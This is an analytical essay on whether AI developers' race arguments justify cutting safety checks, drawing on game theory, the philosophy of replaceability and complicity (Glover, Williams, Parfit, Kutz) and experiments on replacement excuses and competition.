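AI developers also compete over many releases. Abraham and colleagues extended their game to many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then, both sides collect ordinary returns. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, each company gets 1 in a round without AGI if both are careful and 0.5 if both cut, while a company that cuts alone gets 1.2. Each company also threatens to cut forever if the other cuts once. With these invented figures, the threat keeps both companies careful as long as the chance of AGI arriving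 in any one round is below about 55%. Above that, the future returns at stake are too small to outweigh the gain from cutting now. The threat also fails if neither company can see what the other is doing.

Abraham and colleagues cite Han and co-authors (2021) on how competitors can use rewards, punishments and sanctions to encourage cooperation in a race. In Han's evolutionary approach, developers copy strategies that have done well instead of calculating the best one. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact that the leader and the laggard can both have reason to keep. The laggard stays out of one area of technology, and in return the leader shares findings from other areas. In Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), conditions for cooperation can also arise when the model includes risks that accumulate over time.

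### How the prediction can make itself true

In the coordination game, where cutting checks lowers everyone's payoff by 3, the company's choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. Let r be the probability that the rival keeps its checks. The company's expected payoff is 6r + (1 − r) if it keeps its checks and 5r + 3(1 − r) if it cuts them. Keeping them is better only if r is above two-thirds.

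Suppose both companies would like to keep their checks, but each thinks there is only a 60% chance that the other will, so both cut them. Each then sees the other cutting and concludes that its pessimism was justified, although neither would have cut its checks if it had trusted the other a little more. The prediction that "they will do it anyway" came true because both companies acted on it. Developers that get their forecasts from the same AI model could easily share this pessimism.

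Fear of losing makes cooperation harder. In the model from *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the worse losing is, the more confident each side must be that the other will hold back, though the harm of losing doesn't affect whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20%, and disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, each side needs to be about 44% confident that the other will hold back. If losing is five times as bad, that rises to about 71%. A speech that makes losing seem worse can therefore break an agreement even if it doesn't change anyone's view of how dangerous AI is.

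Replaceability arguments can have a similar effect in a larger group. Suppose five developers could each release a model that enables a new kind of fraud, and fraudsters need only one. If all five plan to release, each can correctly say that holding back alone would prevent no fraud. But if all five held back, there would be no fraud of this kind. The argument therefore gives a developer a reason not to hold back alone, but no reason to give up on an agreement with the other four.

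Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) worry in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that American talk of a race could push China into one. They see little sign that China is already racing to superintelligence, since it does not talk that way in public and there is less secrecy around AI than there was around nuclear weapons. The American government has also repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which they find odd for a country in an all-out race. But Rohit Krishnan notes in his essay *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has said he believes in superintelligence, and that the Chinese government can redirect money very quickly once it sees an opportunity. If so, China's present restraint is weak evidence about what it will do in two years.

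The models describe players who calculate, while a 2026 laboratory experiment looked at how real people behave in an AI race. A group can fall into this trap even if it calculates imperfectly, as long as it expects the worst of its rivals and acts on that.

### Are developers really in a race?

Overseers can use the models to see what follows if hurrying benefits developers, but some writers doubt that it does. Grace thinks it matters whether the situation really rewards speed, because people cite the need to win to justify serious harm to others. They also cite it to dismiss coordination, assuming that nothing could persuade their competitors to slow down. Both arguments work only if hurrying is in the competitors' interest.

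Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thinks winning the race would matter in two cases, one of which is a sudden leap in self-improvement. But he argues that anyone who expects such a leap should worry most about control, because developers would have no chance to fix the system at one level before it reached the next.

Another dispute is over how much safety rules would delay development, which neither Alexander nor Krishnan measured. Alexander estimates that proposed American rules would add at most 1–2% to training costs. If they lengthened a year of development by the same proportion, the delay would be four to seven days. If Krishnan is right that such rules slow down a whole organisation, the delay could be much longer. A 10% slowdown, for example, would add more than five weeks a year. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so a five-week delay could change who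 comes first, though a four-day delay rarely would.

Krishnan also accepts that some safety work doesn't reduce a developer's lead, because stopping a model from inventing facts or flattering its users is part of making a product that people want to use. He thinks safety rules would do serious damage mainly if AI improves itself, the race with China is close and the rules slow developers substantially. He expects the loser to end up roughly where Europe is now, which he considers "not that bad", if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, but he writes that "losing is forever" if it becomes something like a god.

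### The case that the race is real

Someone making the race argument needs to show only that the rival will not stop and that coming second would do lasting damage. They don't have to show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because in a coordination game, too, the best response to a rival who is going ahead is to go ahead.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that being months behind on AGI could mean being behind permanently. He also argued that a treaty would not hold, because any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see how much power was at stake, and each side would fear that the other was about to break the agreement. That argument has become stronger as AI has begun to speed up its own development. Hunter Ash, another commentator, contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which can deter an attack without being used. If building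 a superintelligence is the same act as using it, a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with when a rival's secret project succeeds. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes both men at length and disagrees with them, but accepts that verifying an agreement would be the hard part.

Aschenbrenner also argued that careful people should want to hurry, because a developer with a comfortable lead can use part of it for safety work later, when the systems are more dangerous. If the company skips four weeks of tests on this year's model, it might have four more weeks to work on a model that could escape human control. Safety researchers might also learn more from that model than from the current one. This is the strongest argument for cutting the tests, and it would be sound if the company kept the time it gained and used it for safety.

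A company that plans to use its lead to slow down would have to do so when slowing down is hardest. Its rival would still be close, the stakes would be higher, and somebody would make the same race argument again. If the company is serious about the plan, it can say now what would make it slow down and let outsiders check that it does.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work for a country either. China might attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and a president who controlled such a system could use it against Americans. They also argue that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned, so it might never spend its lead on safety. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list seven difficult things an American project would have to get right, including keeping its lead, avoiding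 war and building AI that stays under control. They favour an international halt, so they have reason to stress the difficulties. Still, if the project had an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it would have less than a 50% chance of getting all seven right.

Even a government that accepts Aschenbrenner's case can protect a lead without relaxing safety checks. According to Krishnan's summary of Alexander's argument, the United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, and export controls on chips could determine whether its advantage is 30-fold or 1.7-fold. If those figures are roughly right, the government can gain far more by controlling chips than by shortening safety tests.

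## Does it still matter who does the harm?

The arguments so far depend on predictions about what a rival will do. Suppose the prediction is certain, so that if one person refuses to do something harmful, another will do it at the same time with the same result. The conditions for a sound replaceability argument then hold. Philosophers have debated since the 1970s whether the act is permissible in such cases, mostly using examples about weapons, murders and rescues.

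Jonathan Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he does not. Glover points out that the same defence would cover almost any atrocity, because somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. Few people would accept the defence in those cases, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it, especially for a consequentialist, who judges acts entirely by their results.

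When the scientist says "it makes no difference", he may be deciding whether to take the job, defending himself against people who blame him for taking it, or arguing that scientists should drop a rule against such work. Whether someone else would take the job matters a great deal to his decision, much less to whether he is to blame, and hardly at all to whether scientists should keep the rule.

### Deciding what to do

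Replaceability is often a good guide to action. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a rescuer who can save either one person's life or another person's arm. If the rescuer does not save the life, somebody else certainly will, but nobody else can save the arm, so the rescuer should save the arm.

In another of Parfit's cases, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and it takes four people standing on a platform to raise the lift. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten other people on his own. If each rescuer took an equal share of the credit for the miners, joining the other four would count as saving twenty lives and would look better than saving ten. But the other four can raise the lift without him, so if he joined them, ten people would die needlessly. Parfit concludes that benefit and harm depend on counterfactual impact, meaning that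 an act benefits or harms people only if they end up better or worse off than they would have been had the person acted differently.

By that measure, a weapons scientist whose replacement would do identical work harms nobody by taking the job. Glover accepts the reasoning but thinks people apply it too quickly, because identical weapons do not guarantee an identical outcome. If the scientist turns the job down, he could do useful research elsewhere, while the rival who would have replaced him may not care whether his own work is useful. Refusing on principle also makes weapons research slightly less respectable among the scientist's colleagues, whereas a rival who fails to get the job will only complain about the shortage of posts. And the scientist who refuses can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.

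These side effects do not always favour refusing. Glover describes an obscure scientist with a large family to support and almost no chance of other work. Few people would notice his refusal, but his family would suffer. Glover thinks we should accept that taking the job is permissible if the side effects do not count against it.

Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, resisted that conclusion with a similar case. George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health, cannot find work. His wife's job strains the family, and their small children are suffering. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George objects to such research, but the older chemist replies that the laboratory will continue without him, and that the post would otherwise go to someone without George's scruples, who would probably pursue the work more zealously. Taking the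 job would therefore slow the research, so the argument for taking it is closer to the careless-rival argument than to a pure replaceability argument.

A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, must say that George should obviously take the job. Williams thinks this leaves out the idea that each of us is more responsible for what we do than for what other people do. He connects that responsibility with integrity. In his other example, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to free nineteen of them if a visitor named Jim will shoot one himself. Williams allows that Jim may be right to shoot, but denies that this is obvious.

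Williams also doubts that side effects can settle George's case. George is not prominent enough to set an example, and his colleagues have probably made up their minds already. A utilitarian also cannot give much weight to George's guilt, because if taking the job is right, the guilt is irrational. Williams warns that a utilitarian who counted irrational feelings might have to approve of expelling a harmless minority because the majority found its presence unpleasant.

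Glover takes the feelings more seriously, because a scientist who despises himself may lose the self-respect he needs to behave well at all. He is also wary of the plan to take the job and work as slowly as possible, because the scientist would have to pretend constantly and may struggle to confine his lying to one part of his life. George would face the same difficulty if he took the job to sabotage the research, a possibility that Talanker (2021) examines in *George the Chemist*.

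Glover and Williams disagree most sharply over the value of keeping one's hands clean. Glover discusses a principle he names after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person can refuse to take part in a lie even if the lie comes to dominate the world. The weapons scientist might similarly say that the research may happen, but not through him. Glover objects that other people usually suffer as a result. If Jim refuses, he keeps his hands clean, but nineteen more people die, and the man he declined to shoot is killed anyway.

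Williams replies that Jim's reluctance expresses his belief that shooting the man would be wrong, and that if Jim treats it as just an unpleasant feeling to weigh against the lives, he loses touch with his own moral identity. Glover answers that people can examine such feelings and decide to ignore some of them. An atheist who went to church as a child may still feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday, and he is right to disregard the guilt. The example shows that a strong feeling can be mistaken. But unlike George, who still believes that chemical warfare is wrong, the atheist has given up the belief behind his feeling.

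Glover's objection has less force when the outcome is the same either way, because refusing the job then neither helps nor harms the victims. Any reason to take the job must then be something other than the effect on them, such as George's need for a salary.

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) suggests a way to give some weight to who does the harm without making the outcome worse for other people. Under his definition of responsibility, an agent should first make the bad outcome as unlikely as possible and then, if it can, make itself less likely to be the cause. On this ordering, Jim should shoot, because refusing leads to more deaths. A scientist with an identical replacement and another decent job offer should refuse the weapons work. Who does the harm matters here only as a tie-breaker, which is about as much weight as it can have if the outcome-based objection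 is right.

### Answering for the harm

The same prediction is a much weaker defence against blame. *Prevention, Preemption, Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock, 2007) gives an example in which an assassin poisons a victim's coffee and the victim dies. Suppose a second poisoner was waiting nearby and would have used his own poison if the first had lost his nerve. The victim would have died anyway, but only the first poisoner killed him, even though the second was prepared to do the same.

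Philosophers call this preemption, which *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens, 2007) defines as a case where a backup cause would have produced the effect if the actual cause had not. Preemption is a serious problem for the simple theory that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, because that theory implies that the poisoner did not cause the death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption later led David Lewis, the best-known defender of such theories, to revise his own radically.

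In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall separates dependence from production. Suppose a man poisons someone whom another person would otherwise have killed. The death does not depend on the poisoner, but he produces it, because his poison kills the victim. If he says "someone else would have done it," he denies only the dependence. He has not answered the people who blame him, because they blame him for what he produced.

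Harm is overdetermined when two causes both operate and either alone would have been enough to produce it. Parfit imagines two people who shoot a victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would have been fatal. Each can truthfully say that his shot made no difference, and on Parfit's measure of harm, neither harmed the victim. Parfit finds it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly, so he adds that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

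He also has to say who belongs to the group that does the harm, and he chooses the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. Here that group is X and Y. The victim would also have survived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but the definition leaves Astaire out because his conduct is irrelevant.

Parfit does allow some people to use the defence. Suppose X tricks the victim into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save a third person's life, but only by doing something that also kills the victim instantly and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it, and that X is the real murderer. Y would not have killed the victim unless X had already made his death certain. In a companion case, Y kills the poisoned victim without saving anyone, and the victim would have escaped harm only if both X and Y had acted differently.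 Parfit thinks both act wrongly here. The defence is therefore more plausible for someone who acts because the harm is already unavoidable than for someone who would have acted even if it were avoidable.

Parfit's account of group harm fits the case of the waiting poisoner less well. In Parfit's murder cases both people act, but a backup poisoner who is never needed only stands ready. If standing ready counts as acting, the two poisoners together are the smallest group that could have saved the victim. If it does not, Parfit's principle does not explain why the first poisoner acted wrongly, and Hall's idea of production explains it better.

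The philosopher Christopher Kutz addresses a problem about group harm, which Levine summarises in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*. People normally assume that they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could control it, but every member of a group that does terrible harm may truthfully deny both. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2010), Kutz uses the example of the bombing of Dresden and holds everyone who took part accountable for the firestorm. Under his Complicity Principle, quoted in Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, a person who intentionally takes part in a collective wrong is accountable for it "independently of the actual difference I make".

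Taking part requires intending to contribute to something that people do together. For example, one friend may buy wine and another cheese, both intending to have a picnic. Kutz applies this idea to Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose university lab receives money from the US Defense Department. The technology she works on will probably go into weapons. Miriam says that she only works in the lab, but Kutz argues that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. George would be in the same position if he took the job, no matter how slowly he worked or who would have replaced him.

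Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology. Kutz thinks Miriam could not really believe her own excuse, but some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no strain. Pauer-Studer would instead ask whether a person's description of her job is consistent with the rules and aims of the institution she works for. By that test, a self-deceived employee could be complicit even if she was sincere. Neither version covers a lone poisoner who doesn't know he has a backup, since he has not joined anything. He is responsible because he produced the death.

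A person who is responsible for a harm may still deserve little or no blame. Beckers argues that responsibility must be established before blame, and that blame also depends on how bad the outcome was, what it prevented and how much the agent would have had to sacrifice to act otherwise. If Jim shoots one captive, he is responsible for that man's death, but he has a strong defence because the other nineteen survive. Glover also separates judging an act from judging the person who did it. He could admire a Jim who could not bring himself to shoot, while thinking that he chose wrongly, but would not admire a Jim who refused because he had read an article by Williams about integrity.

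### Changing a rule that others rely on

A rule can prevent harm even if one person following it prevents none, as in the example of the five developers and the new kind of fraud.

Glover rejects the question "what if everyone did that?" as a test of a single act. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that a full description of the weapons scientist's act must include the fact that an equally qualified person would take the job if he refused. Once that fact is included, asking what would happen if everyone in his position took the job gives the same answer as asking what would happen if he alone did. Ignoring what others will do can be disastrous. A state that disarmed because universal disarmament would be best might be destroyed if no other state disarmed.

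This is a good reply for the lone scientist, but not for someone who wants to abolish the rule. The actual consequences of abolishing it include the behaviour of everyone who would stop following it.

Glover's best-known example shows how badly people can go wrong by judging such acts separately. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every villager's bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody. The villagers are just as hungry as they were the first week. Glover concludes that each bandit did a hundredth of the total harm, which comes to one lunch.

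Glover calls this the principle of divisibility, and limits it to harms that come in degrees. An election is different because the result changes only at a threshold. If a candidate wins by a thousand votes, one more vote has no direct effect on who wins. But that vote can still matter through what Glover calls spirals. A party that loses votes looks less likely to win next time, so it loses more votes, just as falling confidence in a currency drives away more buyers. People seldom know how many defections will start a spiral, so they cannot safely assume that one more will have no effect.

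Parfit describes fishermen who share a large lake. Any fisherman who stops limiting his catch gets more fish for the next few seasons and takes only a trivial number from each of the others. They all stop, and after a few seasons they cannot feed their children. If they had begun with a rule limiting catches, any of them could have correctly said that one breach would barely affect anyone else, but abolishing the rule would still have ruined them all.

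Glover's own conclusion gives another reason for caution, because he thinks people should sometimes avoid publicising the no-difference argument even when it is correct. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains his worry that people who heard such acts were acceptable would rationalise terrible behaviour by falsely claiming that it made no difference. Glover sees no contradiction in a morality that sometimes has to stay secret, though he accepts that frequent deception would itself do harm. But changing a rule in secret deceives the people who rely on it. If an exception is harmless only while few people know about it, it does not support changing the rule openly.

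The argument can still justify changing a rule if the harm would happen even when everyone bound by the rule followed it. Glover also gives the example of British weapons sales to apartheid South Africa, which people defended by saying that other countries would sell the weapons if Britain did not. If foreign suppliers would have replaced everything that British firms withheld, a British ban would not have reduced South Africa's supply, although it might have encouraged other countries to stop selling. A defender of the sales would therefore need evidence that foreign suppliers would have made up the shortfall if every British firm had stopped selling, not just that a competitor would have filled one firm's order.

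## Do these arguments make people less cautious?

Glover worried that people who heard the no-difference argument would use it to rationalise terrible behaviour. Economists have since tested parts of that worry in experiments where participants can earn money by letting some harm happen. When a person justifies a selfish act by saying "if I don't do it, someone else will", they call this the replacement excuse.

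Most of these economists changed the participants' situation without mentioning an excuse. They made participants replaceable, so that the harm might happen whatever one person chose, or made them compete with each other. Neither change shows what happens when somebody makes the argument out loud. If overseers cut their tests after a briefing about a rival, the cause could be the rival's progress or the way the adviser described it. An experiment would have to vary the adviser's words to tell which.

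### When someone else will do the harm

In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) ran a series of experiments on whether people justify selfish choices with the excuse that someone else would otherwise make them. They found the data "consistent with the possibility" that a clear social norm against an act limits the excuse's effect on behaviour. Their earlier working paper (Bartling and Özdemir, 2017) made a stronger claim. It reported that participants did not use the excuse at all when a norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but were more inclined to act selfishly without such a norm if someone else could otherwise do so. If the limit is real, the excuse should have least effect where everyone agrees that skipping a test is wrong, and most where people still dispute how much testing a model needs.

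In the best-known experiment on morals in markets, Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) let participants earn money by allowing a mouse to die. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) report in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* that 45.9% of the people who decided alone agreed to the killing for €10, while 75.9% did so in a market. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* describes two kinds of market. In one, a single buyer and a single seller could agree on a price of up to €20, and the mouse died if they traded. In that market, 72% of sellers were willing to trade, compared with 76% in a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers.

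The replacement excuse explains little of the gap between markets and decisions made alone. In the two-person market, either trader could save the mouse by refusing, so neither could claim that someone else would step in. The larger market had two spare sellers, which made each seller at least partly replaceable, but the share willing to trade was only four percentage points higher.

Repetition is one possible explanation, because the traders made several decisions and the people deciding alone made just one. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated Falk and Szech's main result, added further treatments and concluded that repeated play, not the market, had caused the change. Ziegler and colleagues disagree in part. They had participants repeat the lone decision as often as the market one and still found somewhat more selfish behaviour in the market. If repetition does weaken people's restraint,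 overseers who face the same decision at every release are at risk even without a rival.

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, isolated replaceability more cleanly. They recruited 252 people in Bonn, mostly undergraduates. Alone, 124 of them decided whether to receive €10 and have one mouse gassed, or receive nothing and save it. The other 128 made the same choice at the same time in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each member who chose the killing received €10, and one such choice was enough to kill all eight mice. A member was therefore pivotal, meaning that their choice decided whether the mice died, only if the other seven all refused.

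Among people who decided alone, 46.0% chose to kill the mouse. In the groups, 58.6% chose to kill, and every mouse in the sixteen groups died. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty-five if replaceability made no difference. The gap may understate the effect of replaceability, because group members were deciding about eight mice instead of one. Falk and colleagues modeled how much participants minded the deaths and estimated that only 8.9% would have killed eight mice if deciding alone.

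They also asked group members to estimate the chance that everyone else had refused. The lower the estimate, the more likely the person was to have chosen the killing, with a rank correlation of −0.54. People who had just taken the money had a motive to say that refusing would have been useless, so the correlation could partly reflect excuses invented afterwards. Falk and colleagues checked for this in a second experiment, where participants could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. People with no stake in the result gave estimates very similar to those of the participants, which makes invented excuses a less likely explanation.

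These participants were less cautious, but most of them were not reasoning badly. Since 58.6% chose the killing, the chance that seven other people would all refuse was about 0.2%. Half the participants put it above 10%, so they overestimated their own influence, and better information would probably have led more of them to take the money. The replaceability argument was almost perfectly sound for any one member, but the groups lost every mouse, while 54% of the mice survived when people decided alone. The five developers who could each enable a new kind of fraud are in the same position.

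In the charity experiment, group members became more selfish when they played a second time, while people deciding alone did not. In another version, members chose one after another, and almost nobody donated after learning that someone earlier had taken the money. An overseer who hears that a rival has already released a comparable model is in a similar situation, except that a second release can add to the harm.

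The largest effect comes from Ziegler and colleagues, who compared markets that differed in how easily one trader could replace another. In the set-up described in their 2020 working paper, five buyers and five sellers traded anonymously, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. Some markets limited each trader to one trade per period, and others allowed three. In the rest, any one trader could supply or buy the market's entire volume, so one person's refusal didn't change the total number of trades as long as others wanted to trade.

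When the market had no limit on trades, 83% of participants tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and cost the charity far more. With a limit of three trades, 32% did, and with a limit of one, 16% did. The volume of trade in the unlimited market was statistically indistinguishable from what completely selfish people would have produced.

A few ruthless traders might have been responsible for most of this trading, since they could trade as much as they liked. To test this, Ziegler and colleagues formed markets only of people whose earlier choices had shown about average concern for the donations. Trading in these markets was just as selfish. They also showed some participants selected information from earlier sessions that led them to expect more trading by others, and those participants traded more themselves. Because the experimenters changed what participants believed, this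 result is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that believing you are replaceable changes your behaviour. The experiment also resembles what happens when overseers receive news about a rival.

Participants took money at the expense of donations even though most recognised a moral norm against it. Of 1,022 participants, 841 said that taking €1 for oneself instead of giving €1.50 to UNICEF was socially inappropriate, and participants disapproved of trading about equally in all three kinds of market. This counts against a general version of Bartling and Özdemir's conclusion, although a norm that people would enforce, or one against a more serious harm, might restrain people more.

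Ziegler and colleagues found in the working paper that traders were too pessimistic about each other's morals. After watching others trade, they concluded that those people did not care about the donations, when many cared but thought that refusing was pointless. Two careful developers could similarly see each other hurry releases and wrongly conclude that the other does not care about safety.

### When somebody makes the argument

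In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) tested the effect of the words themselves. They preregistered their study, recording their plans in advance, and surveyed 2,369 people from a representative sample of the German population. Each participant chose between a flight and a train from Munich to Paris, between an ordinary and an organic cotton T-shirt, and between apples from New Zealand and apples from Germany. The cheaper option always caused more emissions. For example, the flight cost €25 less than the train and emitted 156 kg more carbon dioxide.

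The choices were hypothetical, but the experimenters picked a fifth of the participants at random and acted on one of the three choices each had made. A participant who had chosen the flight received the €25, and one who had chosen the train triggered a donation that paid for a matching cut in emissions.

A control group saw only the options. A second group also read neutral facts, for example that seats were still available and that both journeys would definitely take place. A third group read those facts and the replacement excuse, which for the flight was that someone else might take the seat. The last group read the facts and a waste excuse, which for the flight was that the seat might stay empty. The table shows how much larger the share choosing the high-emission option was in each group than in the control group, in percentage points, after adjusting for differences such as age, income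 and political views.

| What participants read | Flight | T-shirt | Apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | +3.4 | +3.8 | −0.9 |
| Facts and replacement excuse | +5.5 | +5.4 | +0.9 |
| Facts and waste excuse | +12.1 | +11.5 | +7.9 |

In the control group, 29% chose the flight, 36% the ordinary T-shirt and 22% the apples from New Zealand. The replacement excuse had a statistically significant effect on the flight, a borderline one on the T-shirt and none on the apples. But the participants who read the excuse had also read the facts, and subtracting the effect of the facts leaves about two percentage points for the excuse. Danzer and Holzmann do not test this difference in their preliminary draft, and it is smaller than the standard error of either estimate, so the effect of adding the excuse could easily be zero.

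However, participants read only a mild version of the argument, one sentence on a screen saying that somebody else "might" take the seat. An adviser who can name the rival, give a release date and answer objections may have much more influence. The result is therefore weak evidence of how overseers would respond to a detailed case, but it does suggest that the phrase alone has little effect on people who already know the facts.

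The waste excuse worked much better, and it is easy to apply to AI. The company has already paid to train the model and reserved the computers to run it, so leaving the model unused for four weeks can seem wasteful. This argument differs from replaceability, though a speaker may offer both at once.

Both excuses also raised participants' estimates of the share of other people who would choose the flight. Compared with the control group, the estimate was 3.7 percentage points higher with the replacement excuse and 6.0 points higher with the waste excuse, even though the waste excuse implies that other people will leave the seat empty. Danzer and Holzmann suggest that participants may have distorted their beliefs to make their own choices more acceptable. An overseer who wants to release could similarly distort an estimate of how close the rival is.

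### When there is a rival

Competition might make people less cautious even without an argument for relaxing checks. Earlier experiments on competition and morals gave conflicting results, perhaps because each team created competition and measured morality in its own way. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, therefore asked many independent teams to each design an online experiment with one competitive and one non-competitive condition. They received 95 designs, selected 50 at random and ran the 45 for which the teams delivered working software. A total of 18,123 people took part, about 400 in each experiment.

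Competition made behaviour slightly less moral on average. When Huber and colleagues analysed every experiment in the same way, the effect was 0.086 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.144. If moral behaviour follows a bell curve, the average person in competition behaved less morally than about 53% of people who were not competing, compared with 50% if competition made no difference.

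The effect also varied between designs by much more than chance would produce. The standard deviation of the true effects was about 0.17, twice the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. Behaviour clearly improved in one of the 45 experiments and clearly worsened in four. Huber and colleagues found no clear effect among the half of the designs that other teams had rated most highly. So competition does not reliably make people behave worse, and a single experiment is weak evidence about competition in general.

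That warning applies to the experiment closest to the AI case. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs, each taking the role of a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round they chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, and then saw each other's choice. The rules were as follows:

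1. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps.
2. Each player earns 1 unit if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
3. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from then on each round has a 20% chance of being the last.
4. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2. If the players tie, each gets half.
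5. A player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

A winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds of the 60% version, for example, had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the results supported neither. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but people chose it 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected each person's taste for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

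The rules may explain part of the first failure. Suppose a race in the 90% version lasts nine rounds, the average length, and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and gets 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins outright, has only a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 units. A player who chooses Unsafe in every round can expect only about 12. The 90% version therefore heavily penalized constant risk-taking but still rewarded a small cut in safety.

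After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the version with a maximum risk of 10%. In that version, people chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, narrowly but significantly more than in the other two. (One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but in both the summary statistics and the discussion, Unsafe choices were most common at 10%.) The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In models that adjust for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the differences between the versions were no longer significant.

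Fernández Domingos and Han found, in analyses they had not planned in advance, that people chose Unsafe more often when their rival had done so in the previous round. In one of the simpler models, the rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 2.3, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The estimate from their preregistered model was smaller and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). They warn that none of these figures isolates cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything both players have done so far.

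Still, other experiments make the pattern more believable. In Falk and colleagues' charity experiment, people stopped donating once someone else had taken the money. In Ziegler and colleagues' markets, traders who expected more trading from others also traded more. A specific report that a rival has dropped a check may therefore affect overseers more than a general sense of competition.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Being behind was significantly associated with choosing Unsafe in one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.11). The significant association applied to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the combined coefficients show a slight tendency for those further ahead to choose Unsafe more.

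The experiment also gave every participant a rival, so the results cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one. An Unsafe choice endangered only the chooser's own earnings, whereas a developer that cuts its tests puts other people at risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han did not test a race argument either. All participants read the same instructions about technological supremacy, so we can't tell whether that phrase made them less careful. The careless-rival and lost-lead arguments rest on the claims that a reckless rival would cause a disaster and that losing the lead would do lasting damage, but the researchers didn't compare participants who were told these things with participants who weren't. Danzer and Holzmann's sentence about a seat on a plane is a poor substitute for either claim.

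### From students to chief executives

The people in these experiments have little in common with the leaders of an AI developer. Falk and colleagues studied mainly undergraduates. Among Huber and colleagues' online participants, 39% were students and 34% had full-time jobs. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race were 28.5 years old on average, and 44% were from South Africa. Danzer and Holzmann used a representative sample of Germans, which provides better evidence about the public but not about chief executives.

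The sums were also tiny compared with what a release is worth, though this matters less than it might seem. In the model that Falk and colleagues use, a person who weighs consequences takes the money if

chance of being pivotal × moral cost of the harm ≤ money gained.

Suppose someone minds the deaths of eight mice as much as losing €40. That person will refuse €10 when deciding alone, but accept it once the chance of being pivotal falls to 25%. If both amounts were a million times larger, the threshold would still be 25%. The model therefore gives no reason to think high stakes alone would make executives immune to the argument. It does not cover people who refuse whatever the consequences. Falk and colleagues found some people like this, as 17.9% turned down the money despite being certain that this would save nothing.

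Executives have more reason than the participants to think that their choices matter. In the unlimited market, another trader could take over a trade almost at once, with exactly the same effect on the donations, but a rival developer may be months behind and may release a model with different weaknesses. Executives also act in public, whereas Falk and colleagues paid their participants in sealed envelopes to keep their choices private. An executive who expects staff, journalists and courts to examine a decision may be more careful than an anonymous student.

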